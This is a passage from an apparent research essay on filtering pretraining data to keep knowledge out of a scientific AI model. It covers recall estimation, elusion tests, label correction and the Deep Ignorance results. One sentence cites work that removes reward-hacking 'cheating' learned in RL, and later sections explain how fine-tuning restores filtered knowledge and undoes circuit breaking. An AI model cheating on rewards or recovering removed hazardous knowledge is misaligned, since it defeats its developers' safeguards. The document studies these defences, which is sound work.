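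This is promising for human-related content, which is entangled with many other subjects, but the evidence comes from models with at most 254 million parameters and from measures of loss. The texts that the labels missed may also have been unusually easy for the reserved part of the network to absorb. An unlabelled Spanish story shares its language with the labelled ones, but the paper on the stadium crowd has little in common with a labelled psychology paper, so the reserved part might contribute nothing to predicting it. Human-related content would also take up far more of a scientific corpus than biology did of Wikipedia, so the damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects could be greater. Unlike a model trained on filtered data, the intact network would also model people until someone deleted the reserved part.

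Two later papers extend the approach. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that removable modules trained with gradient routing closely match data filtering across model sizes, as does another method, FT-LoRA. The routed modules did better than FT-LoRA when labels were incomplete, though the paper says this benefit needs further study. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied routing to models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, using a detector that always missed certain kinds of cheating. However, it removed unwanted behaviors learned in later training rather than knowledge from a pretraining corpus.

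### One abstract under each method

For the abstract on door handles, suppose a token classifier flags the five words in sentence 3 that give the volunteers' opinion, all of sentence 4 except "the coating", and nothing else. With token removal, the model would read them like this, with a square for each hidden word:

> ■ ■ ■ the coated handles ■ ■ bare steel, although swabs found the same number of bacteria on both. ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ the coating ■ ■ ■ ■.

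The bacteria count survives, which a sentence filter would have lost. So does "although", a faint sign that somebody expected a different result.

| Method | What the model reads | What it can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Document filter removes the abstract | nothing | nothing |
| Document filter keeps the abstract | all five sentences | all five sentences |
| Sentence filter | sentences 1, 2 and 5 | sentences 1, 2 and 5 |
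| Loss masking | all five sentences | every word except the flagged ones, which still serve as context |
| Token removal | sentences 1, 2 and 5 and the remains of 3 and 4 | the same words |
| Selective gradient masking, abstract labelled as target | all five sentences | all five, but the deletion takes the chemistry with it |
| Selective gradient masking, abstract labelled as uncertain | all five sentences | all five, but the deletion should take much of what sentences 3 and 4 taught |

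Every filter that keeps any of the abstract also keeps sentence 5. Selective gradient masking might remove what the model learns from that sentence, but only if the reserved part of the model has already learned from other papers that people dislike fingerprints.

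## Estimating precision and recall on a real corpus

After running a filter on millions of papers, developers know how many it removed but not how many human-related papers it missed. They can only estimate that number by reading a sample, and the sample they need depends on prevalence, the share of the unfiltered corpus that is human-related. Suppose a corpus has 10 million papers, and the filter has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate (the share of papers that are not human-related but are removed anyway, out of all papers that are not human-related) of 5 percent.

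### One filter at two prevalences

| | 30% human-related | 1% human-related |
|---|---|---|
| Human-related papers | 3,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Human-related papers removed | 2,850,000 | 95,000 |
| Human-related papers missed | 150,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless papers removed | 350,000 | 495,000 |
| Papers kept | 6,800,000 | 9,410,000 |
| Precision | 89% | 16% |
| Elusion rate | 2.2% | 0.05% |

The elusion rate is the share of the kept corpus that belongs to the target. A prevalence of 30 percent is plausible for a collection like peS2o, which includes many medicine and psychology papers. A collection of physics and chemistry papers might have a prevalence of 1 percent.

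Precision follows from the other three quantities:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With 95 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate, precision is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035) = 0.89 at 30 percent prevalence and 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) = 0.16 at 1 percent. The filter's error rates are the same in both corpora, but the second has 99 harmless papers for every human-related one, so most of the papers it flags are harmless. To reach even 50 percent precision there, the filter would need a false positive rate below 1 percent.

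On a test set that is half human-related, the same filter would have a precision of 95 percent. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor estimate of precision on a real corpus. Recall on the test set is a better estimate of recall on the corpus, because recall doesn't depend on the number of harmless papers. This holds only if the human-related papers in the test set resemble those in the corpus. The few human-related papers in a physics collection would probably be harder to recognise than a typical psychology paper, so recall would probably be lower too.

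### Why recall costs more to measure

Developers estimate precision by reading a random sample of the papers the filter removed. A sample of 400 usually gives an estimate within 3 or 4 percentage points of the true precision at either prevalence.

To estimate recall, a team could label a random sample of the corpus before filtering and check how many of the human-related papers the filter removes. If 30 percent of the corpus is human-related, a sample of 1,000 papers would include about 300 human-related ones, enough to estimate recall to within 2.5 percentage points. At 1 percent, the same sample would include only about 10, and the team would have to label about 30,000 papers to find 300.

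The alternative is to sample the removed and kept papers separately and estimate how many human-related papers each group contains. The sample used to measure precision already provides the estimate for the removed papers. The number kept is harder to estimate because a good filter leaves few human-related papers among many others. If 30 percent of the corpus is human-related, a sample of 400 kept papers would contain about nine that the filter missed. If only 1 percent is, four out of five such samples would contain none.

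Small samples also tend to make recall look better than it is. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the example of a search that returned 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and missed 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it didn't return. The true recall is 25 percent, but if people read 100 documents from each group, the estimates average 31 percent. If the sample of unreturned documents contains no relevant ones, the estimate is 100 percent. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own work a reason to sample less. He recommends reporting an interval instead of a single figure. His preferred method works out which numbers of relevant documents in each group would fit the samples, draws many pairs of these numbers at random and calculates the recall for each pair.

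### The elusion test and the rule of three

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for years, because one side in a lawsuit may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones. In technology-assisted review (TAR), software ranks the documents and people read the most promising. They then check for relevant documents they missed by reading a random sample of the discarded ones, which is called an elusion test. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation, Part II*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, explains that these tests are replacing random samples of the whole collection, partly because such samples take so much work when relevant documents are rare. Courts use elusion tests too. The law firm Sidley describes a 2023 patent case over a portable cooling fan in which an order required the plaintiff to redo part of its search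 and run one.

Suppose developers run one on a filtered corpus and find no human-related papers. If the elusion rate is e, the chance that one random paper is harmless is 1 − e, and the chance that n papers are all harmless is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest elusion rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

- (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
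- e ≈ 3 / n, because ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small

This is the rule of three. If 3,000 papers contain no hit, the elusion rate is below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. What that guarantees about recall depends on prevalence:

| | 30% human-related | 1% human-related |
|---|---|---|
| Papers kept | about 6.7 million | about 9.4 million |
| Most human-related papers that could remain | 6,700 | 9,400 |
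| Lowest recall compatible with this | 99.8% | 91% |
| Sample with no hits needed to guarantee 99% recall | about 670 | about 28,000 |

At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, the same result would guarantee a recall of only about 5 percent. An elusion rate means little without the prevalence. A filter that removes nothing has an elusion rate equal to the prevalence, so in the 1 percent corpus, 99 percent of the papers it keeps would be harmless.

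The filter with 95 percent recall would fail this test at 30 percent prevalence, where 3,000 kept papers would contain about 66 misses. At 1 percent prevalence, they would contain 1.6 misses on average, with a one in five chance of containing none. Finding zero, one, two or three misses would give recall estimates of 100, 97, 94 and 91 percent, and any of these results would be plausible.

Legal reviewers often sample about 2,400 documents. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), 2,399 are enough to estimate elusion with 95 percent confidence and a margin of error of 2 percent, which led to "an odd fixation" on that number. The margin applies to the elusion rate, not recall. In the 1 percent corpus, an elusion rate 2 points too low would leave 188,000 human-related papers uncounted, more than the corpus contains. The real margin is narrower at such low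 rates, but Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, warn that samples of this size still give only a coarse estimate of recall, which can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

### What an elusion sample can leave out

An elusion test also gives the wrong answer if the sample omits some of the kept documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with an invented example of 5 million documents, though its author advises plaintiffs' lawyers and so has reason to want stricter tests. In the example, reviewers marked 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and never read the other 4 million. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 / 330,000, or 76 percent. But only 225,000 of the documents marked as relevant really were, and the reviewers had wrongly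 rejected another 300,000. Recall is therefore 225,000 / 605,000, or 37 percent.

Real reviews have shown similar gaps. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) studied reviews for a large lawsuit in Ireland. ACEDS reports that in one case, estimated recall was 94 percent from an elusion sample alone but 65 percent from a sample of all the documents. In 2026, the law firm Redgrave compared an AI tool with a conventional review by 24 people on 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the AI found 88 percent of the relevant documents and the human team found 64 percent. The elusion test had put the human team's recall at 100 percent because the ranking software had discarded nothing relevant. The team missed documents because its reviewers rejected relevant ones that the software had shown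 them.

In a two-stage filter, the documents that the blocklist flags and the classifier then restores form a similar group. Developers who sample only documents that the blocklist never flagged will not see any of the classifier's mistakes. The restored documents are a small part of the corpus but probably include many of the human-related documents that the filter misses, so they need a separate sample. Grossman and Cormack similarly criticize legal reviews that validate only the ranking software and ignore the relevant documents lost to keyword searches and human reviewers.

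Readers also need to judge each paper without knowing whether the classifier kept or removed it. A reader who knows that a paper was kept will expect it to be harmless, and may not look closely at, for example, what an epidemic model assumes about frightened people. Developers can avoid this by shuffling the removed and kept papers together and hiding the classifier's scores.

### Stopping rules in systematic reviews

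Medical researchers who want to find every study on a question face much the same problem. Software ranks the records from a database search, and people screen them from the top until they decide to stop. In one method described in *When to stop reviewing*, they first screen a random 100 of 10,000 records and, if five are relevant, stop after finding 500. The paper calls this imprecise. Five relevant records in a sample of 100 are compatible with a total of anywhere from about 160 to 1,130, so researchers who stop at 500 might leave more than half of the relevant studies unread.

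More elaborate stopping rules can also miss their recall target. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* describes a rule that lets reviewers choose a target recall. When the target was 95 percent, median recall was below it on two of the four test datasets. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* argues that reviewers should be able to say how confident they are of having reached a given recall. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 reviews that had excluded records automatically, but 57 of them didn't report when or why they had stopped.

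Filter developers could adopt the same standard and report, for example, that recall is at least 95 percent with 95 percent confidence. Systematic reviews usually aim for 95 percent recall to match human screeners, but that would be a low target for a STEM AI.

### Sampling where misses are likely

Developers can find more misses with the same amount of reading by dividing the kept papers into groups, or strata, and sampling some more heavily than others. They estimate the number of misses in each stratum and add the results:

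missed papers = sum over strata of (papers in stratum × share of hits in its sample)

Webber notes that stratified sampling improves the estimate when the strata differ in how many relevant documents they contain. The classifier's score is an obvious way to divide the papers, because most misses probably score just below the threshold.

Pinterest uses a similar method to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that is more likely to sample an item if many people saw it and a risk model gave it a high score. The estimate then divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, which cancels the bias towards high scores. Over a year of daily samples, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling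 by views alone. In a simulation, it made the confidence interval 46 percent narrower. Relying much more heavily on the score made the interval wider again, because a few low-scoring violations then had very large weights in the estimate.

The same problem would be serious for human-related content. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 misses in the 1 percent corpus are among 410,000 papers just below the threshold, and the other 1,000 are among 9 million papers with very low scores. If developers read 2,000 papers from the first stratum and 1,000 from the second, they will find about 20 misses in the first, which is a good basis for an estimate, and probably none in the second. But by the rule of three, the second stratum could still hold 27,000 misses, so they can't rule out a recall as low as about 75 percent. If they found one miss there, it would add 9,000 to the estimated number of misses.

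Papers like the one on the stadium crowd would be in that second stratum, because the classifier fails to detect that they are about people. Dividing the low-scoring papers by field would help, since human-related papers are more likely in epidemiology, traffic engineering or fisheries research than in crystallography. Developers could read several hundred low-scoring papers from each of the likely fields and fewer from the rest. They would still need some from every field, because they may overlook the same kinds of papers as the classifier when they guess which fields are likely.

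### Correcting for wrong labels

Nobody can read 28,000 papers cheaply, so developers will want a language model to label the sample. The labels will contain errors, and if the error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen estimator can correct for them. It comes from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. Sensitivity is the labeller's own recall, and specificity is the share of harmless papers that it labels harmless. The share of papers that it labels human-related, the apparent rate, is a mixture of correct and false detections:

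apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this formula to correct an automated judge that looked for similar pairs across reviews of scientific papers. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. A labeller this good would do quite well on many tasks. Applied to the papers that the filter kept, it would give these results:

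| | 30% human-related | 1% human-related |
|---|---|---|
| True elusion rate | 2.21% | 0.05% |
| Apparent elusion rate | 5.04% | 3.24% |
| Missed papers, true number | 150,000 | 5,000 |
| Missed papers, uncorrected estimate | about 340,000 | about 300,000 |

The correction works in the first corpus, where (0.0504 − 0.0319) / 0.839 = 0.022. In the second, nearly all the detections are false, and the correction has to recover 0.05 percent by subtracting 3.19 percent from 3.24 percent. The 3.19 percent comes from three mistakes in 94 cases, which is compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 9 percent. Even if the false positive rate were known exactly, a little under half of all samples of 3,000 papers would give a negative estimate of the elusion rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the estimate is negative whenever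 the apparent rate is below the false positive rate. The estimate also becomes unstable when the labeller is poor, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), because the denominator is then close to zero.

When the target is rare, it is better to have people check the papers that the model labels as human-related. If the model labelled 100,000 kept papers from the 1 percent corpus, it would mark about 3,200 as human-related, and people who read those would find about 46 real misses. If they read 3,200 kept papers chosen at random, they would find fewer than two. Checking removes the false positives, so the count omits only the misses that the model fails to recognise.

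Checking the model's detections will not reveal the papers it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that looked for faults in the work of AI agents and caught only about a fifth of them. On one set of agents it flagged none, and the paper points out that this puts no limit on how many there were. Likewise, a model that classifies all crowd simulations as harmless physics would give an elusion rate of zero for them, however many the filter had missed. Developers have to measure the model's sensitivity on papers like the ones the filter misses, because an estimate from ordinary psychology papers will be far too high. The Rogan–Gladen formula assumes that sensitivity is the same throughout, so Dobi and colleagues have people check a random part of the sample that the model labelled.

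Human labels are imperfect too. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* warns that people who screen records make mistakes from fatigue and tend to include too much. Grossman and Cormack estimate that one expert's labels for an entire collection, measured against a second expert's, would have a recall and precision of about 65 percent each. With a majority vote of three experts, both might rise to about 75 percent. Those figures are for relevance to a legal request, and a clear definition of human-related content might produce better agreement. But a measured recall of 99 percent is hard to interpret if the readers who measured it would agree on only 90 percent of the human-related papers.

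### The recall of the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist

The blocklist for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* has a published recall of 98 percent on two test sets, the second of which adds only web documents that the blocklist had already flagged. The published rates and the sizes of the test sets are enough to reconstruct the counts:

| Second test set | Documents | Flagged by the blocklist |
|---|---|---|
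| Target papers and rewritten versions | 9,782 | 9,588 |
| Target web documents | 1,027 | 1,027 |
| Harmless papers and other texts | 12,884 | 6,864 |
| Harmless web documents | 6,637 | 6,637 |

These counts reproduce the published precision of 44.02 percent. They also show that the rise in recall from 98.02 to 98.21 percent came entirely from the 1,027 target web documents.

The blocklist flagged 13,501 of the 19,521 harmless documents in this test, a false positive rate of 69 percent. On the real pretraining data, it flagged 8.42 percent of all documents. A model labelled about 11.4 percent of the flagged web documents as belonging to the target, so the blocklist's false positive rate there was probably about 7.5 percent. The harmless documents in the test are unusually hard for a blocklist because they are mostly biology papers and web pages that it had already flagged. Precision is still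 higher in the test than on the web, at 44 percent compared with 11 percent, because more than a third of the test documents belong to the target.

A test set that differs this much from the corpus is also a poor guide to recall. Nine tenths of its target documents come from 2,444 papers, each included in its original form and in about three rewritten versions. These papers belong to the same collection as the papers that supplied the blocklist's terms. The result is good evidence that the blocklist catches virology papers, which are plentiful in peS2o, but much weaker evidence that it catches web pages explaining laboratory methods in plain language. A page with fewer than two listed terms could not have entered the test.

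The blocklist left about 375 million pretraining documents unflagged and flagged about 3.9 million that belong to the target, if the 11.4 percent holds throughout. Its recall on the web therefore depends on how many target documents are among the unflagged ones:

| Share of unflagged documents that belong to the target | Target documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 38,000 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 375,000 | 91% |
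| 1% | 3.75 million | 51% |

The last row is unlikely for a subject with such a distinctive vocabulary, and the models trained on the filtered data did have less knowledge of it. An elusion test could have ruled that row out with little work. Finding no target documents in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged documents would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, that recall was at least 91 percent. A test set made only of flagged documents would be far more misleading for a human-related blocklist, which would miss much more.

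### Recall by length and by field

Recall is usually measured by document, but a model learns from tokens. If the 10 million papers have the same mix as peS2o, about a fifth are full papers of 4,400 words and the rest are abstracts of 190. The 150,000 papers missed at 30 percent prevalence would contain 28.5 million words if they were all abstracts, or 660 million if they were all full papers. Suppose the filter catches 99 percent of the human-related abstracts but only 80 percent of the full papers. Its recall is still 95 percent by document, but about 83 percent by word.

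Token-weighted recall is easy to define:

token-weighted recall = tokens in human-related papers removed / tokens in all human-related papers

To estimate the share of kept text that comes from human-related papers, developers can make a paper's chance of being sampled proportional to its length, much as Dobi and colleagues weight an item by the number of people who saw it. A paper that the training mixture repeats six times should count six times. This measure treats every word of a human-related paper as human-related, including 58 paragraphs of marine biology in the paper on fishing patrols. A stricter method is to pick random words from the kept corpus and read the paragraph around each one. The share of those paragraphs that are human-related gives an elusion rate for passages. This method also applies to filters that work on passages or tokens.

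An average over fields can hide even more. These invented figures also add up to 3 million human-related papers and a recall of 95 percent:

| Field | Human-related papers | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology and social sciences | 1,300,000 | 13,000 | 99% |
| Medicine | 1,500,000 | 45,000 | 97% |
| Engineering and computing | 180,000 | 72,000 | 60% |
| Physics and mathematics | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0% |

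The filter misses every human-related paper in physics and mathematics, but catching them all would raise average recall by less than one point. An elusion test on 3,000 kept papers would find 66 misses, about nine of them from these two fields, and developers who only counted the misses wouldn't notice that the filter fails there. They should record each paper's field and whether people are its subject, its source of data or a modelling assumption. A single sample can then give estimates for many groups, as it does at Pinterest, though the rarer groups will need extra papers.

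Developers can directly check the filter's recall on any type of paper they can think of. For example, they could find 100 papers on crowd models by hand, without using the classifier, and count how many the filter removes. By the rule of three, recall on crowd models is below 3 percent if the filter removes none of them and above 97 percent if it removes all 100, provided the 100 are typical. Papers found by searching for "pedestrian" may be easier to catch than those that call people "particles".

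## What the hazardous-biology experiments show about missed text

A sample of the kept papers shows roughly how much target text a filter missed, but not how much a model would learn from it. A recall of 95 percent may be enough if models learn little from text that appears only rarely in training, but even 99 percent may be too low if they can learn a subject from scattered fragments. To find out, developers have to train models on filtered text and test them. So far they have done this mainly for hazardous biology and medicine.

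### The *Deep Ignorance* training runs

*Deep Ignorance* compares several training runs of the same 6.9-billion-parameter model in which only the filter changed. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion from web pages and 50 billion in an annealing stage that added scientific papers. The filtered models trained on some documents twice to reach the same total. The compute contract for all the runs was $476,000, which is probably why there is only one model per filter.

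The developers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-choice questions about proxy knowledge, so guessing scores about 25 percent. They used a multiple-choice version with 868 of the questions and a "cloze" version with 1,076.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Classifier at 0.5 in both stages | 0.94% | 2.02% | 38.02% | 29.37% |
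| Classifier at 0.0105 in both stages | not reported | 4.96% | 35.25% | 25.74% |
| Classifier at 0.0105, then blocklist alone | not reported | 9.36% | 36.75% | 25.19% |
| Blocklist alone, then classifier at 0.0105 | 8.42% | 4.96% | 33.99% | 26.77% |
| Blocklist alone in both stages | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.37% | 24.44% |

In every row that mentions the classifier, it reviewed only documents that the blocklist had flagged. The strictest filter, in the last row, reduced the cloze score to chance but left the multiple-choice score about 10 points above chance.

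### Shortcuts and the two test formats

In the multiple-choice version, the model sees the question and all four answers and picks a letter. It can therefore find the right answer by comparing the four. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, higher than the unfiltered model's score in the table.

In the cloze version, the model sees only the question. The developers calculate how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation:

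score of an answer = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and each p is the probability the model gave to one of them. Dividing by n keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. The model processes each answer separately, so it can't compare their lengths or detect contradictions between them. The developers dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option.

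To reduce guessing in the multiple-choice version, they gave three larger models the answers without the questions. These models scored between 50 and 55 percent. All three were right on 405 questions, which the developers classed as shortcut questions and set aside. A separate table in the paper, with slightly different scores from the one above, shows what those questions do to the result:

| Filter | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | Other 868 questions |
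|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Blocklist alone, then classifier at 0.0105 | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Blocklist alone in both stages | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

The shortcut questions make the strictly filtered model look more knowledgeable than it is, since it scores 40 percent with them and 35 percent without. They also exaggerate the effect of filtering, which lowers the score by 13 points with them and 8.5 without. Shortcuts apparently work better for a model trained on some of the relevant biology.

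Models can probably still guess the answers to some of the other 868 questions, because a question stayed in if even one of the three larger models got it wrong. Those models' scores on the full set imply that they answered between 27 and 34 percent of the 868 correctly without reading the questions. A filtered model that scores 34 or 35 percent may therefore know very little hazardous biology.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The developers mixed deliberately false biology papers into the annealing data, expecting them to reduce the models' knowledge of biology. When they later fine-tuned these models on real papers, the false papers did not consistently add protection and sometimes reduced it. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions, even though it contained few correct facts.

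The developers also checked whether the filtered models were simply less used to multiple-choice questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 documents in that format. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

The cloze score is harder to inflate but less sensitive. Even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance. A model that has partly learned a fact might pick the right answer from a list but assign a higher probability to a wrong one when given the question alone. A cloze score of 24 percent is good evidence that the filter removed most of what the unfiltered model had learned, but it doesn't prove that the filter removed everything.

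### What the loosest filter left behind

The test can't distinguish between the four stricter filters. With 868 questions, a score near 35 percent can shift by about 3 points either way depending on which questions happen to be chosen, and the four multiple-choice scores are within 3 points of each other. The best filter also differs between the two formats.

The paper's comparison omits the loosest filter, with the classifier at 0.5, but EleutherAI published its scores with the models. This filter lowered scores less than each of the four stricter filters did on both formats. It lowered the multiple-choice score by 5.0 points and the cloze score by 7.0, about 65 percent of the stricter filters' average reductions of 7.6 and 10.8.

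Removing fewer than 1 percent of pretraining documents and 2 percent of annealing documents produced about two thirds of the effect. Removing documents that scored below 0.5 produced the rest, so some of these must have taught the model something about the target.

If a small share of missed text restores a larger share of the knowledge, developers need higher recall than they might expect. The blocklist flagged about 3.9 million pretraining documents that Llama labelled as belonging to the target. If the classifier caught 90 percent of them at a threshold of 0.5, the loosest filter would have left a tenth of this text in the corpus, and the model would have kept about a third of the knowledge that the stricter filters removed. The 90 percent is a guess, and harmless documents on neighbouring subjects may also have contributed to the knowledge it kept.

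The strictest filter must also have missed some relevant text, because it removed only documents with two or more listed terms. The cloze score suggests that the missed text wasn't enough for this model to answer these questions. It doesn't show how much text was missed, so a score at chance can't replace an estimate of recall.

The released models also provide some evidence about where the knowledge came from. After training only on web pages, the unfiltered model scored 36.06 percent on the cloze version. Annealing raised this by just 0.3 points, although the developers had included extra scientific text to improve the WMDP-Bio score. The multiple-choice score rose by 4.7 points, perhaps partly because the annealing data also contained millions of example questions and instructions. Missed web pages may therefore matter as much as missed papers, at least when the pages far outnumber the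 papers. A model pretrained without a filter and annealed with one would help settle this, but the suite doesn't include such a model.

Removing too much text did little visible damage to general test scores. The average score on four general tests was 56.1 percent without a filter and 55.5 percent with the strictest one. With the other filters it ranged from 55.8 to 57.9 percent, mostly because scores varied widely on one test, which asks for the last word of a passage. Scores on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, fell from 44.9 to 43.2 percent under the strictest filter.

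### Anthropic's 33 percent

Chen and colleagues report that their filter reduced performance on hazardous questions by "33% relative". The model trained on unfiltered text answered 33.7 percent of the WMDP questions correctly, and the one trained on filtered text answered 30.8 percent. They count only the part of each score above the 25 percent that guessing would give:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

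Above-chance performance fell by about 33 percent, or 2.9 points, which is 4 percent of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. The unfiltered model had closed only 12 percent of that gap.

Subtracting the score for guessing is reasonable, but it makes the percentage reduction sensitive to small errors. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction would be either 25 or 41 percent. The drop is probably real, since it is several times the margin, but its relative size is uncertain.

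By the same calculation, the effect of the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* was 42 percent on the multiple-choice version and slightly over 100 percent on the cloze version. These figures don't show that it was better than Chen and colleagues' filter, because the experiments differed. Chen and colleagues tested knowledge of several kinds of weapons, didn't exclude shortcut questions and used a model that had less knowledge to begin with. They also built the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so both of their models trained on the same number of documents, with no repeats.

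About two thirds of the above-chance score remained after filtering. Some of it may have come from shortcuts, some from text that the filter missed, and the rest from general chemistry and biology, which Chen and colleagues wanted to keep. A single score can't show how much each contributed, and a filter with better recall could fix only the part that came from missed text.

### Deliberately wrong labels

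Rathi and Radford tested more directly how a filter's mistakes affect the model. They took the labels from their best token classifier, flipped a random share of them, and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on text filtered using the altered labels. A flipped label makes the filter keep a medical token or hide a harmless one.

The classifier already disagreed with the original labels on 11 percent of tokens, so its accuracy a was 0.89. If r is the share of labels they flipped, the total error rate is:

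error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The last term accounts for wrong labels that become right when flipped. Flipping 5 percent of the labels raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 percent.

Even small increases of this kind made filtering much less effective. The slowdown compares the filtered model's compute with the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. It followed a power law, so a few extra mistakes reduced it sharply when the error rate was low, but made less difference when the rate was already high because little protection remained.

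A likely reason is that a good filter leaves so little target text that a few mistakes multiply it. Suppose a filter has a recall of 95 percent and someone flips 5 percent of its decisions:

new recall = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The share of target text that stays in the corpus rises from 5 to 9.5 percent, so the model trains on almost twice as much of it. The same flips would leave that share at 50 percent for a filter with 50 percent recall.

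Random flips are a convenient test, but they leave scraps of every medical topic in the corpus, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kind of text each time. It might catch nearly everything about surgery and miss most advice on nutrition. Average loss on medical papers could be the same in both cases, but the second model would have learned a good deal about nutrition. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training against the target subject, also used medicine and lists missed subdomains as an open question. Such systematic misses are more relevant to a filter that overlooks every crowd model, and random flips are a poor test for them.

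### Very aggressive thresholds

Developers who can't build an accurate classifier can lower the threshold of an inaccurate one until it misses very little. Rathi and Radford tried this by masking larger and larger shares of the training tokens. An aggressive filter hides nearly all the medical text and a large part of everything else. Rathi and Radford argue that a big enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains, but that too little medical text is left for it to learn medicine.

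The results partly support this. As the models grew, those trained with more aggressive filters came closer to the best available tradeoff between removing medical knowledge and keeping general knowledge. But at any given size, aggressive filtering also made the models worse at everything else. The largest model had 521 million parameters, so the claim that enough scale makes up for this loss is an extrapolation.

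Rathi and Radford conclude that even bad classifiers can make effective filters, but they ran this experiment with their best classifier. If a classifier scored the stadium crowd paper near zero, the filter would keep the paper at almost any threshold.

Losing harmless text would also matter more for a scientific corpus than for the web, because there is less text to replace it. In the corpus of 10 million papers, of which 30 percent are human-related, a filter with 95 percent recall that also removes 5 percent of harmless papers leaves 150,000 human-related papers and 6.65 million harmless ones. A much lower threshold might raise recall to 99.5 percent but remove 60 percent of the harmless papers, leaving 15,000 human-related papers and 2.8 million harmless ones. If the developers had planned to repeat the harmless papers six times, as Kandpal and colleagues did with peS2o, they would have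 to repeat them about fourteen times to train on the same amount of text. The missed papers would be repeated more often too, which would undo part of the gain from higher recall.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeating training data gave diminishing returns after about four passes. In its own experiments with filters that select text for quality, it finds that using no filter can work best. A STEM AI needs its filter to remove human-related content, not to improve quality, but its developers would face the same shortage of text.

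### Restoring the knowledge with further training

Robustness can mean that filtering still works when the filter makes some errors, or that the model resists later attempts to teach it what the filter removed. A filter can do well on one and badly on the other. *Deep Ignorance* is mostly about the second, because anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public.

The developers fine-tuned their models on the expert-selected papers that the WMDP-Bio questions came from. They trained for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than in any earlier test of this kind that they could find. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one.

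The experiments also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes the unwanted subject. An unfiltered model with circuit breaking scored 29.5 percent on the multiple-choice version of the test, lower than any model that relied on filtering alone. But fine-tuning quickly undid the effect, even on Wikipedia articles with no hazardous content. Fine-tuning on the same articles didn't change the filtered models' scores. This suggests that circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the model, while filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

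One variation comes close to an experiment on missed text. The developers fine-tuned models on the 80,000 removed annealing documents with the highest classifier scores, about 150 million tokens. This raised the WMDP-Bio scores less than the same amount of text from the expert-selected papers, especially on the cloze version. Fine-tuning on the removed text therefore didn't undo the filter's effect. The comparison favours the expert-selected papers, though, because they contain the answers to the questions. The developers also tested the removed text only at the end of training, and the same documents might have a different effect if they were scattered through pretraining.

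The developers don't consider 300 million tokens a large amount. It is about one token for every 1,800 the model had already read, and someone able to run 100 steps could probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good data would be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

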